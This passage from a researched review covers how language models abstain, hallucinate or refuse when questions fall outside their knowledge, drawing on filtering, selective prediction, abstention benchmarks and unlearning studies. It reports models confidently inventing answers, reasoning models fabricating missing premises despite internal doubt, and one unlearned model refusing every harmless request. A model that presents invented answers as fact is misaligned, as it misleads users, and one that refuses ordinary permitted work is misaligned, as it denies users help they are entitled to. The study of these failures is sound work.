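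Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running publication series, which their filter had dated by the year each series began. The model may have learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the training data included later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. A developer removing a subject from training data faces the same difficulty, because relevant facts can appear in documents whose labels suggest a different subject.

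Neither study measured how often these models admit that they don't know about a later event. The test of 1,744 events counted both "I don't know" and a confident invention as failures, so the published scores don't separate the two. More than 99% of the answers about later events failed even the lenient standard. The 2024 experiments on Llama 2 give some reason to expect TypewriterLM to invent answers. TypewriterLM's fine-tuning answers came from passages in old documents, and probably few were admissions of ignorance.

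### A genome model without certain viruses

A model that returns only numbers can't flag an unfamiliar input in words. Evo 2 learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text, and its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter version's predictions of how mutations affect these viruses with laboratory measurements. The average correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, so the predictions were close to chance. Further training sometimes undid the effect of the exclusion.

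As long as the gap remained, it limited what the model could contribute to misuse. But Evo 2 still scored every mutation, and scores based on almost no relevant knowledge looked like any others. A researcher who didn't know what the developers had excluded could mistake a nearly random ranking for a real prediction.

### Choosing a real step that doesn't apply

Developers can also narrow a general model's possible answers by restricting it to a manual. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGFLOWBENCH*, tested this with 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer. They gave ten general models a flowchart in the prompt and told them to recommend one step from it at a time, or no step if the operator's report matched nothing in it.

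The researchers wrote 838 pairs of conversations with the help of a language model. In one conversation per pair, the operator reported only what the flowchart anticipated. In the other, the operator also made remarks that the flowchart didn't cover. There were 1,654 of these remarks in total. About half described a symptom with no matching branch, such as a faint new mark on a guide rail. Others reported an undocumented fault or asked about something unrelated, such as where to find a safety document.

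The table shows how six of the models responded to these remarks. The last two columns give the share of real but wrong steps for two of the three kinds of remark.

| Model | Declined correctly | Invented a step | Chose a real but wrong step | Wrong step: unlisted symptom | Wrong step: unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 81.3% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 37.1% | 10.1% |
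| GPT-4o Mini | 58.3% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 50.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 54.7% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 59.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.4% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 70.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 27.4% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 78.2% | 42.7% |

The ten models rarely invented steps, so the manual probably helped prevent that kind of error. They chose a real but wrong step much more often, and the rate varied widely between models. GPT-OSS invented the fewest steps but chose a wrong one 43.1% of the time, so a company that checked only for invented steps would have rated it too highly. Size didn't reliably predict performance, since Llama 3.3 did better than two newer Llama models with more parameters.

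Every model did worst on remarks about symptoms that the flowchart didn't list. Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute this to wording, because these remarks shared the most vocabulary with the manual. That is plausible, but the kinds of remark also differed in other ways. For example, a new mark on a machine seems to call for technical action, while a question about a document doesn't. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also have been defensible, since an operator who notices an extra mark might still need to finish the current inspection. When people checked a sample, most of their disagreements with the automatic judge were about whether a loosely worded reply had recommended a step.

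The instructions caused part of the problem. The researchers rewrote the prompt so that the model first had to decide whether the flowchart covered the operator's report. Among the three models that had declined most often, the rate of real but wrong steps then fell by 6.7 to 14.2 percentage points, to between 9.0% and 11.6%. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

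After giving a wrong step, the models chose the correct next step only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time when the operator returned to the flowchart, compared with 70.1% to 85.0% in conversations without unexpected remarks. The scripted operator ignored the wrong advice, which may have made recovery harder than it would be with a real person. After correctly declining, the models almost never declined a valid report on the next turn.

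Software that checks whether a recommended step appears in the manual would approve all of these wrong steps. To catch them, a company would need to check the operator's report against the conditions for taking the recommended step.

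## Whether models decline questions they cannot answer

The troubleshooting models failed mostly by recommending a step when they should have recommended none. Developers can reduce such errors with selective prediction, in which a system estimates its confidence in each answer and withholds any that fall below a threshold. The system only has to detect answers that are probably wrong, whereas an OOD detector has to detect unfamiliar questions.

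### Coverage, risk and Chow's rule

Two numbers describe how such a system performs:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too. The best threshold depends on what errors cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs W, abstaining costs a smaller amount A, and a right answer costs nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering costs (1 − p)W on average, so the system should answer only if:

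p > 1 − A/W

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character rather than identify it. If a wrong statement about a tax deduction is five times as bad as no statement, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If an invented dose is 100 times as bad as no answer, the threshold is 99%.

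Suppose the tax assistant receives 100 in-scope questions, 90 of which it can answer correctly, and 100 out-of-scope questions, 10 of which it can answer correctly. The table compares three ways of running it.

| Policy | In-scope answered (right) | Out-of-scope answered (right) | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 (90) | 100 (10) | 100% | 50% |
| Use a threshold | 80 (76) | 30 (3) | 55% | 28% |
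| Use a threshold with better confidence estimates | 80 (76) | 10 (1) | 45% | 14% |

With the ordinary threshold, 27 of the 31 wrong answers are to out-of-scope questions. The better estimates prevent 18 of those errors and lose only two right answers. The in-scope results don't change, so a company that tested its assistant only with tax questions would measure a 5% risk in both cases.

### Why a model's own confidence fails on a mixture

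In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that the model answers by selecting words from the passage. They then tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections, with sources such as news articles and trivia. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right, between 40% and 48% on four of the other collections, and 18% on the fifth. Declining every unfamiliar question would therefore have withheld many correct answers.

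When the model gave its chosen answer a probability of 60%, that answer was right about 80% of the time for SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time for unfamiliar questions. No single probability threshold for answering suits both groups, because one low enough to accept the correct SQuAD answers also accepts many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

The problem arises when SQuAD questions are mixed with questions from other sources. Selective prediction needs only a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the model's own probability did this about as well as more complex methods when the questions were all from SQuAD or all from other sources.

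Kamath and colleagues' remedy was a calibrator, a separate program that predicts whether the model's answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model hadn't seen and 1,600 questions from one unfamiliar collection, then tested it with a different one. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping accuracy at 80% or 90%, averaged over all 20 pairings of collections.

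| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after training the model on some unfamiliar questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect confidence estimates | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator achieved more than two-thirds of its gain in coverage without training on any unfamiliar questions, and adding them raised coverage by only 2.4 percentage points. Even the best calibrator was far from perfect, especially at the stricter accuracy. Passage length was also among its most useful features, and removing it lowered coverage to 51.7%. Passages in the different collections differ greatly in length, so the calibrator was probably relying partly on which collection a question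 came from. Questions from a company's customers may not be distinguishable in this way.

In the second row, training the question-answering model itself on some unfamiliar questions made it slightly broader, but the same questions helped more when used to train the calibrator. When the extra questions came from the same collection as the test, they helped more in the question-answering model. Broader training was therefore the better choice only when the developers knew which unfamiliar questions to expect.

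What the calibrator learned carried over unevenly, as with OOD detectors that have seen a few unfamiliar examples. For two collections that used web page snippets, training on one helped with the other, but none of the others helped much with questions that required combining several facts.

Kamath and colleagues improved the results further by running the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the probabilities. This method reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy on its own and 60.0% with the calibrator, but it takes 30 times the computation.

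### Questions that nobody could answer

Kamath and colleagues tested their confidence scores on a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The calibrator scored 54.0, only slightly above the 48.9 baseline from treating every question alike. Predicting a model's errors appears to be a different skill from recognizing that a question can't be answered.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied mainly the second skill in *AbstentionBench*. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, because a fact is missing, a premise is false, the answer is unknown or a matter of opinion, the user's intent is unclear, or the model's information may be out of date. In one example, a dog's owner knows the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers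 counted any response without a definite answer, including a request for more information, as an abstention.

How often the 20 tested language models abstained varied widely between datasets. Some abstained almost every time on questions about famously unknown facts and almost never on medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

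Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, with the ordinary chat models they were made from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in math and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. One reasoning model made up the missing part of a math problem and then solved the problem. When the researchers raised that model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell.

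Two models are a small sample, and the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on only 88% of the responses they checked. But the researchers found a similar drop in a family of models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from sample answers and people's preferences, then fell in the final stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to give a definite answer even when none exists.

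Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, each told that information might be missing. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse at abstaining. All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the analysis.

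The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning but kept going. Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubts in the reasoning that were absent from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes further and concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. If so, developers need to change how models respond to unanswerable questions more than they need to improve models' ability to recognize them.

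Training reasoning models to abstain seems fairly easy. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four of them with a reward that penalized further reasoning once a model had settled whether the question was missing information. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training steps were enough to restore abstention, and that a probe detected missing premises from the model's activations equally well throughout training.

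Most of these questions are the wrong kind for the tax assistant. A pharmacist could answer the parent's question about paracetamol, but the assistant should decline it because its own answer would probably be wrong.

### Whether more knowledge brings better self-knowledge

A model trained on more text might also be better at recognizing what its training didn't cover. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) offers some support for this. With the right prompt, a model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and these estimates were better calibrated in larger models. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct.

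Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily trained models avoided fewer questions and made more plausible errors.

Both can be true under Chow's rule, because whether a model abstains depends on its estimate of p and on its threshold, and training can improve the estimate while lowering the threshold. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Abstaining then scores the same as an error, so the threshold falls to 0 and guessing is never worse, as in the reinforcement learning experiments on Llama 2. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, attribute much of the overconfidence in current models to this kind of scoring. They add that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards also worsens calibration, so the estimate of p may get worse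 too.

To see how models balance the two, a benchmark has to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this with 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The models had no search tools, and their instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the main score is:

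index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A model gains by answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so the index rewards a threshold of about 50%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among all the questions the model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Larger models gave more correct answers but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude Opus 4.1 had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but the best index score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by always answering "I don't know."

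Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, has kept testing new models. The table converts some of its published results into answers per 100 questions. The last column is close to selective risk but leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
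| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 65 | 22 | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026, revised questions | 59 | 5 | 11% | 7% |

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are trustworthy. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often. The hallucination rate is useful for judging what a model does when it lacks the answer, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the selective risk, which is the share of the model's attempted answers that are wrong.

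The two Claude Fable models illustrate Zhou and colleagues' concern. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy the company had measured at the time, but it attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with its predecessor, it gave about two more right answers and about two more wrong answers per 100 questions, which left the index unchanged. The Decoder describes a similar change in Claude Opus 5, whose index was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, although its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

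But a knowledgeable model can still decline questions it can't answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version with revised questions, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 is still the most accurate at 68%, but its index of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

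These results refute the idea that greater knowledge makes a model guess when it doesn't know the answer. They don't establish that the Gemini models are better at recognizing what they don't know, because each result shows a model at only one confidence threshold. If Fable 5.1 withheld its least confident answers until it answered as few questions as Gemini 4 Carbon, its risk would also fall, but the published scores don't show by how much.

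### Small and specialized models

Small models know less, but some decline to answer far more often than large ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the 1-billion-parameter model scored −1 on the index, while others of about its size scored between −70 and −89. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' rankings, it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%.

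MiniCPM5-1B achieved this by declining the great majority of questions. Declining so often makes the model very predictable and safer than one that guesses, but it is weak evidence that the model knows which questions it can answer, because a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0%.

MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the series with 2.6 billion parameters, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all the questions right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so it was wrong on roughly 70% of those it attempted. Qwen3.5 9B got twice as many right but guessed much more, so it scored −53 on the index, compared with −12 for MiniCPM5-2B.

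MiniCPM5-2B probably has some ability to pick the questions it can answer. If it had chosen them at random, its results would imply that it could answer more than a quarter of the whole test, well above the much larger Qwen model's 16%. But the answers it gives are still wrong more often than right, so a company couldn't rely on them. Training a small model to abstain limits how often it misleads people but doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks.

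All these small models had general training, so their results aren't evidence of what narrowing the subject matter does. None of the benchmarks above compares a language model pretrained on one field with a general model on how often each declines questions outside that field. That comparison would best settle whether a tax model trained from scratch would decline the dosing question.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) comes closest to testing this, though it covers programs that detect errors rather than models that abstain. Chundru and Biswas trained DeBERTa, a general language model, to judge whether a text was faithful to its source. Its AUROC was 97.7% on new examples of the same general kind, but fell to 51.5%, about what guessing would give, on biomedical claims paired with evidence from research papers.

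They then fine-tuned several models on 484 of the biomedical claims. PubMedBERT, which had been pretrained on biomedical papers, reached an AUROC of 80.8%. DeBERTa reached 58.2%, or 61.0% if it had learned the general task first. This suggests specialized pretraining can help a model recognize errors within its field, which would let it answer more questions at the same risk.

The advantage is uncertain because the test had only 106 claims. The evidence supported about 65% of them, so approving every claim would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for PubMedBERT. Chundru and Biswas also didn't test PubMedBERT outside biomedicine, where a narrow model's confidence matters most for safety.

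The general detector failed cautiously on biomedical claims. Its scores match those of a program that labels every claim false, so a system that relied on it would have declined everything. Kamath and colleagues' model was instead overconfident on unfamiliar questions. A company therefore can't assume that a confidence estimate will fail cautiously outside its training data, and would have to test it with out-of-scope questions before relying on it.

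## Can a model refuse a subject that was removed from it?

A company that removes a subject on purpose knows what is missing, so it can train the model to refuse questions about that subject and may not need a confidence estimate. Wu objected that a model can't reliably refuse what it doesn't understand. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing medicine from pretraining data and teaching the models to refuse medical questions.

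### Removing medicine word by word

Most filters delete whole documents, which Rathi and Radford considered too coarse. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. Medical text is similarly scattered. Only about 23% of the educational web pages they used contained no medical tokens, and in the pages that a classifier labeled medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore leaves in some medical text and removes a lot of other text.

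To filter individual tokens, the researchers first had to label them. They used a tool that breaks a language model's activations into recognizable concepts and selected 600 medical ones. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these concepts, along with related neighboring tokens, then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it over the whole collection. Symptoms, diagnoses and treatments counted as medicine, but pregnancy, childcare and public health did not, so a parent's question about a feverish child falls close to the boundary.

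They tried two ways of filtering a token:

- In loss masking, the model still reads the medical token as context, but never trains on predicting it.
- In token removal, a placeholder also takes the token's place, so the model never sees it.

Suppose a page contains "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch," and the classifier marks "inserted the catheter." Loss masking still lets the model use those three words to predict "before lunch," whereas token removal leaves it with "The nurse" and some placeholders.

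Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each kind of filtered data and on unfiltered data. In the largest models, token removal slowed learning to predict medical text 7,000-fold, while document filtering slowed it only about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The gap between 7,000 and 30 probably exaggerates the difference in the models' medical knowledge. A model that has never been trained to produce the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability, however well it understands the rest of the sentence. The researchers recognized a version of this problem and also gave the largest models multiple-choice exams. On two medical exams, the document-filtered and token-filtered models all scored near chance, though the token-filtered models did worse on one of them. Scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology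 after token filtering.

### Medical answers without medical knowledge

The researchers also trained the largest models to hold a conversation, then asked them health questions that people often search for. They had not yet trained the models to refuse these questions. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be about four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and at least ten times less correct. Answers to ordinary requests stayed about as good as before.

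Rathi and Radford published the answers to five randomly chosen questions. The table summarizes three of them.

| Question | Document filtering | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do adults get botulism? | From food, but with *Salmonella* and other wrong microbes as causes | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Through the formation of a larger cell by cell division |
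| How does a cold differ from Covid? | A cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F | Both involve temperatures below 0°C | Both involve a lack of heat |
| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | It is a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas | Diet and exercise can correct diabetes | Yes, and later no, with general remarks on therapy |

None of the 15 answers from filtered models contained an admission of ignorance. The sample is tiny and the models are small, but the result suggests that filtering removed the facts without removing the habit of answering, which the models had learned from their conversation training. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* couldn't show this because the models only ranked answers supplied to them.

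Some mistakes are also more dangerous than others. The claim that botulism comes from social media is unlikely to fool anyone. The document-filtered model's false description of diabetic retinopathy, which is really an eye disease, reads like an encyclopedia entry and could fool someone just diagnosed with it. A model that has lost most of its medical knowledge may therefore be more dangerous to the parent asking about paracetamol than one that has lost nearly all of it, because the first model still has enough medical vocabulary to sound right.

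### Refusal training after filtering

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on health questions paired with one-sentence refusals and ordinary requests paired with normal answers. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

Developers filtered medicine out of three models' training in different ways and trained all three on the same refusals. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a company couldn't use it.

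These results contradict the simple version of Wu's argument, since the model with the least medical knowledge refused medical questions best. But a refusal rate can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so the unfiltered model must have answered at least half of the medical questions it was trained to refuse. More or better refusal training might have narrowed the gap.

The document-filtered model's failure also depended on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. It still refused medical questions a little less often than the unfiltered model, and the token-removal model still did clearly best.

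These differences fit Rathi and Radford's explanation that the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Loss masking leaves medical words in the model's context, so they aren't entirely new to it, and document filtering leaves thousands of pages that contain a few medical words. Only token removal takes most of the medical vocabulary out of the training data.

If the explanation is right, the model has learned to refuse questions with unfamiliar words rather than questions about medicine. It might also refuse a legitimate question about a tax that parliament introduced after the model's training ended. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because it included only health questions and ordinary requests.

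Token filtering also made small models worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, more so than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford conclude that developers can't expect fine control over several removed subjects, so developers probably couldn't have the model answer questions about one and refuse questions about another.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

The success with medicine seems to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which filtering made models worse at recognizing toxic text or made their refusals less durable. O'Brien and colleagues faced the same conflict after filtering out dangerous biology. It would be resolved if, as they hypothesize, filtering works for precise facts learned from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, trying to comply with harmful requests, or following a set of principles. Maini's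 and Li's teams had both suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it. If the hypothesis is right, that is true only of tendencies.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the versions trained on filtered data didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. By contrast, its own biology-filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning for thousands of steps.

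The medical results mostly support the hypothesis. Filtering lowered exam scores to about chance but didn't change the models' tendency to answer, which is why they wrote confidently about botulism. The part of the reasoning that depends on medical knowledge being rare fits less well, because more than three-quarters of the documents contained at least one medical token and filtering still worked. The precision of medical facts may matter more than their rarity.

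The hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about which protections last than as a claim about what filtering does at first. Filtering can clearly weaken a tendency. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictest filter halved toxic writing. But filtering didn't make the remaining toxicity easier to control. After the same treatments, Li and colleagues' model trained without 4chan text was usually more toxic than the one trained with it.

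It also doesn't predict whether a model will refuse well. The document-filtered and token-filtered models had both lost most of their medical knowledge, but only one of the two filters improved refusals. Refusing is a tendency, and developers have to teach it regardless of which facts the model has. Whether the filter left a clear sign that the subject has come up seems to affect how easily the model learns to refuse. A direct test would filter a set of facts and a tendency out of the same data, using the same method, and compare the resulting refusals. These experiments differ in their models, filters and tests.

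### Pushing a subject toward a random point

Filtering is no help to a developer whose model is already trained. Unlearning is much cheaper than pretraining again, and one of the most common methods is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It changes the activations that text from the forget domain produces in one layer of the network. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss that training minimizes:

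L = ‖M(x) − c·u‖² + β · ‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²

Here x is text from the forget domain and y is text from the retain domain. M gives the activations of the model being trained, and M₀ gives those of a frozen copy of the original. The unit vector u has a random direction, c sets the target's distance along u, and β sets the weight of the retain domain.

If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 20, the target is (12, 16) for every sentence about pathogens. As training brings the activations closer to that point, the later layers receive less information about what the sentence says. The second term penalizes any change in how the model processes everything else.

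A random direction has no particular meaning in the model. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to the direction of any given concept. By the paper's formula, the chance that their overlap exceeds 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is below three in a billion. But the direction has to stay fixed for the method to work. In a variant of RMU that adds the random vector to the original activations, a fixed vector lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and hacking from 54.4% to 26.5%, about what guessing would give. When the researchers drew a new vector at every step, the vectors' effects canceled out and accuracy stayed at 53.1%.

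Like circuit breaking, RMU doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the lost answer.

### Gibberish, invention or a trained refusal

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that what the model gave in place of the answer depended on the type of method.

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, so the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. These models tended to repeat meaningless symbols, and they lost much of their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. RMU did far less damage, but the model often gave fluent but made-up answers, such as an invented description of the painkiller Vioxx. Training on "I don't know" produced refusals, but the model could still pick many of the right answers in a multiple-choice test, so the training had mostly suppressed the knowledge without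 removing it.

Gu and colleagues then tried to combine real forgetting with refusal. Their method, ReVa, further trains a model that has already gone through unlearning, using an RMU-style loss with a refusal direction in place of the random one. They calculated the refusal direction from the model's activations on 20 prompts it had declined. They then tested whether refusals lasted by asking a follow-up question after each one. The last column of the table shows the share of refusals the model maintained.

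| Method | Refused the first time | Refused both times | Refusals that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| BLUR (a related method) | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

After RMU alone, the model almost never admitted that it didn't know the answer, although it had lost the knowledge. Ordinary "I don't know" training got the model to refuse when first asked, but it dropped most of those refusals when asked again. The model kept to its refusals much more consistently after ReVa training, which took about six minutes instead of three and a half hours. Even so, the models tried to answer more than a third of the questions about a subject they no longer knew.

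The refusals also didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the ReVa models chose it only 7% to 9% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. Some gradient-ascent models chose it very often, but because they favored the last option whatever it contained. They chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when it replaced "I don't know." When the researchers shuffled the options, two of these models chose "I don't know" 19% and 21% of the time, close to the rate for random guessing.

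A refusal direction can also affect requests unrelated to the removed subject. When Dang and colleagues used one as the target, Llama-3 8B went from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them. Its score on a general multiple-choice exam fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so the exam alone would not have revealed the problem. Gu and colleagues report no comparable damage from ReVa. The difference may come from the direction itself, since Dang and colleagues derived theirs by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones rather than by using questions a model had declined.

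Random targets can have side effects too. Dang and colleagues had a Mistral model label positive statements as positive or negative after unlearning with a random target vector. It gave neither label 93% of the time, though the original model always gave one. Another Mistral model with a random target, tested on negative statements, gave neither label only 0.5% of the time. Both models had been trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking, so a developer would have had little reason to expect either result.

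Other methods teach the replacement answer word by word. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes training a model to answer "No idea" to questions about chosen historical topics. The researchers asked 400 questions about neighboring topics in ten wordings each. About 4.2% of the 4,000 replies were refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The 400 questions came from the retain set used in training, so the rate could be higher for neighboring questions the model was not trained on.

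Training a reasoning model to change only its final answer is not enough, because the model can reason its way back to a forgotten fact. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared three kinds of training examples by their average score for forgetting and general usefulness. Examples in which the written reasoning led plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.60. Changing only the final answer to "I don't know" scored 0.56, and putting a flat refusal in the reasoning scored 0.48.

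### When a refusal reflects real ignorance

A refusal is informative only if the model doesn't have the answer. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, call this combination honest ignorance and set three conditions for it:

1. When forced to choose among given answers, the model should neither favor the forgotten answer nor consistently rank it last.
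2. It should decline questions about the forgotten subject but not others.
3. Its other abilities should stay about the same.

The ban on ranking the answer last is there because a model that always avoids the right answer still reveals it. Anyone who knew about the habit could ask the model to rank the options, then choose the bottom one.

The method trains forgetting and refusal separately. One part of the loss lowers the probability of only the words to be forgotten, such as a person's name. For refusals, the researchers tell a frozen copy of the model that the information is unavailable, then train the model to imitate the copy's replies. The copy sometimes completes a name once part of it has appeared, so the researchers block those words to keep the model from relearning them.

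They tested this on models that process images and text, using invented people with photographs and biographies. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model got the top score for the quality of its refusals, and its performance on people it should remember held up. But its accuracy on forced-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 49% to 1.7%. Random guessing would score that low only if each question had about 60 options, so the model was either avoiding the right answer, which the first condition forbids, or declining to choose. The 8-billion-parameter version dropped to 5% on the original questions but still got 40% right on the benchmark's separate test set, compared with 61% before unlearning. These results are clearly better than having the models invent answers, but they don't show that the models no longer knew about the forgotten people.

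### The dispute over the safest replacement

Researchers disagree about what an unlearned model should do, partly because they compare it with different ideals. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) takes a model that never trained on the fact as the standard. The unlearned model should be as uncertain as that one, where uncertainty is the entropy of its possible answers:

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y), summed over all possible answers y

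Suppose a model that never learned someone's birthplace would spread its probability evenly over four towns, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. A model that names one wrong town with complete confidence after unlearning has an entropy of 0 bits, so it fails the test even though it no longer gives the right answer. According to the paper, refusal is also a sign that unlearning worked, because a modern chat model refuses when it doesn't know something.

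That last step is doubtful. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were trained without most medical content, and they invented answers until they were taught to refuse. Larger chat models with more careful training may do better, but a model can be uncertain without admitting it. An unlearning method could therefore produce a model that behaves like one that never learned the subject and still misleads the parent.

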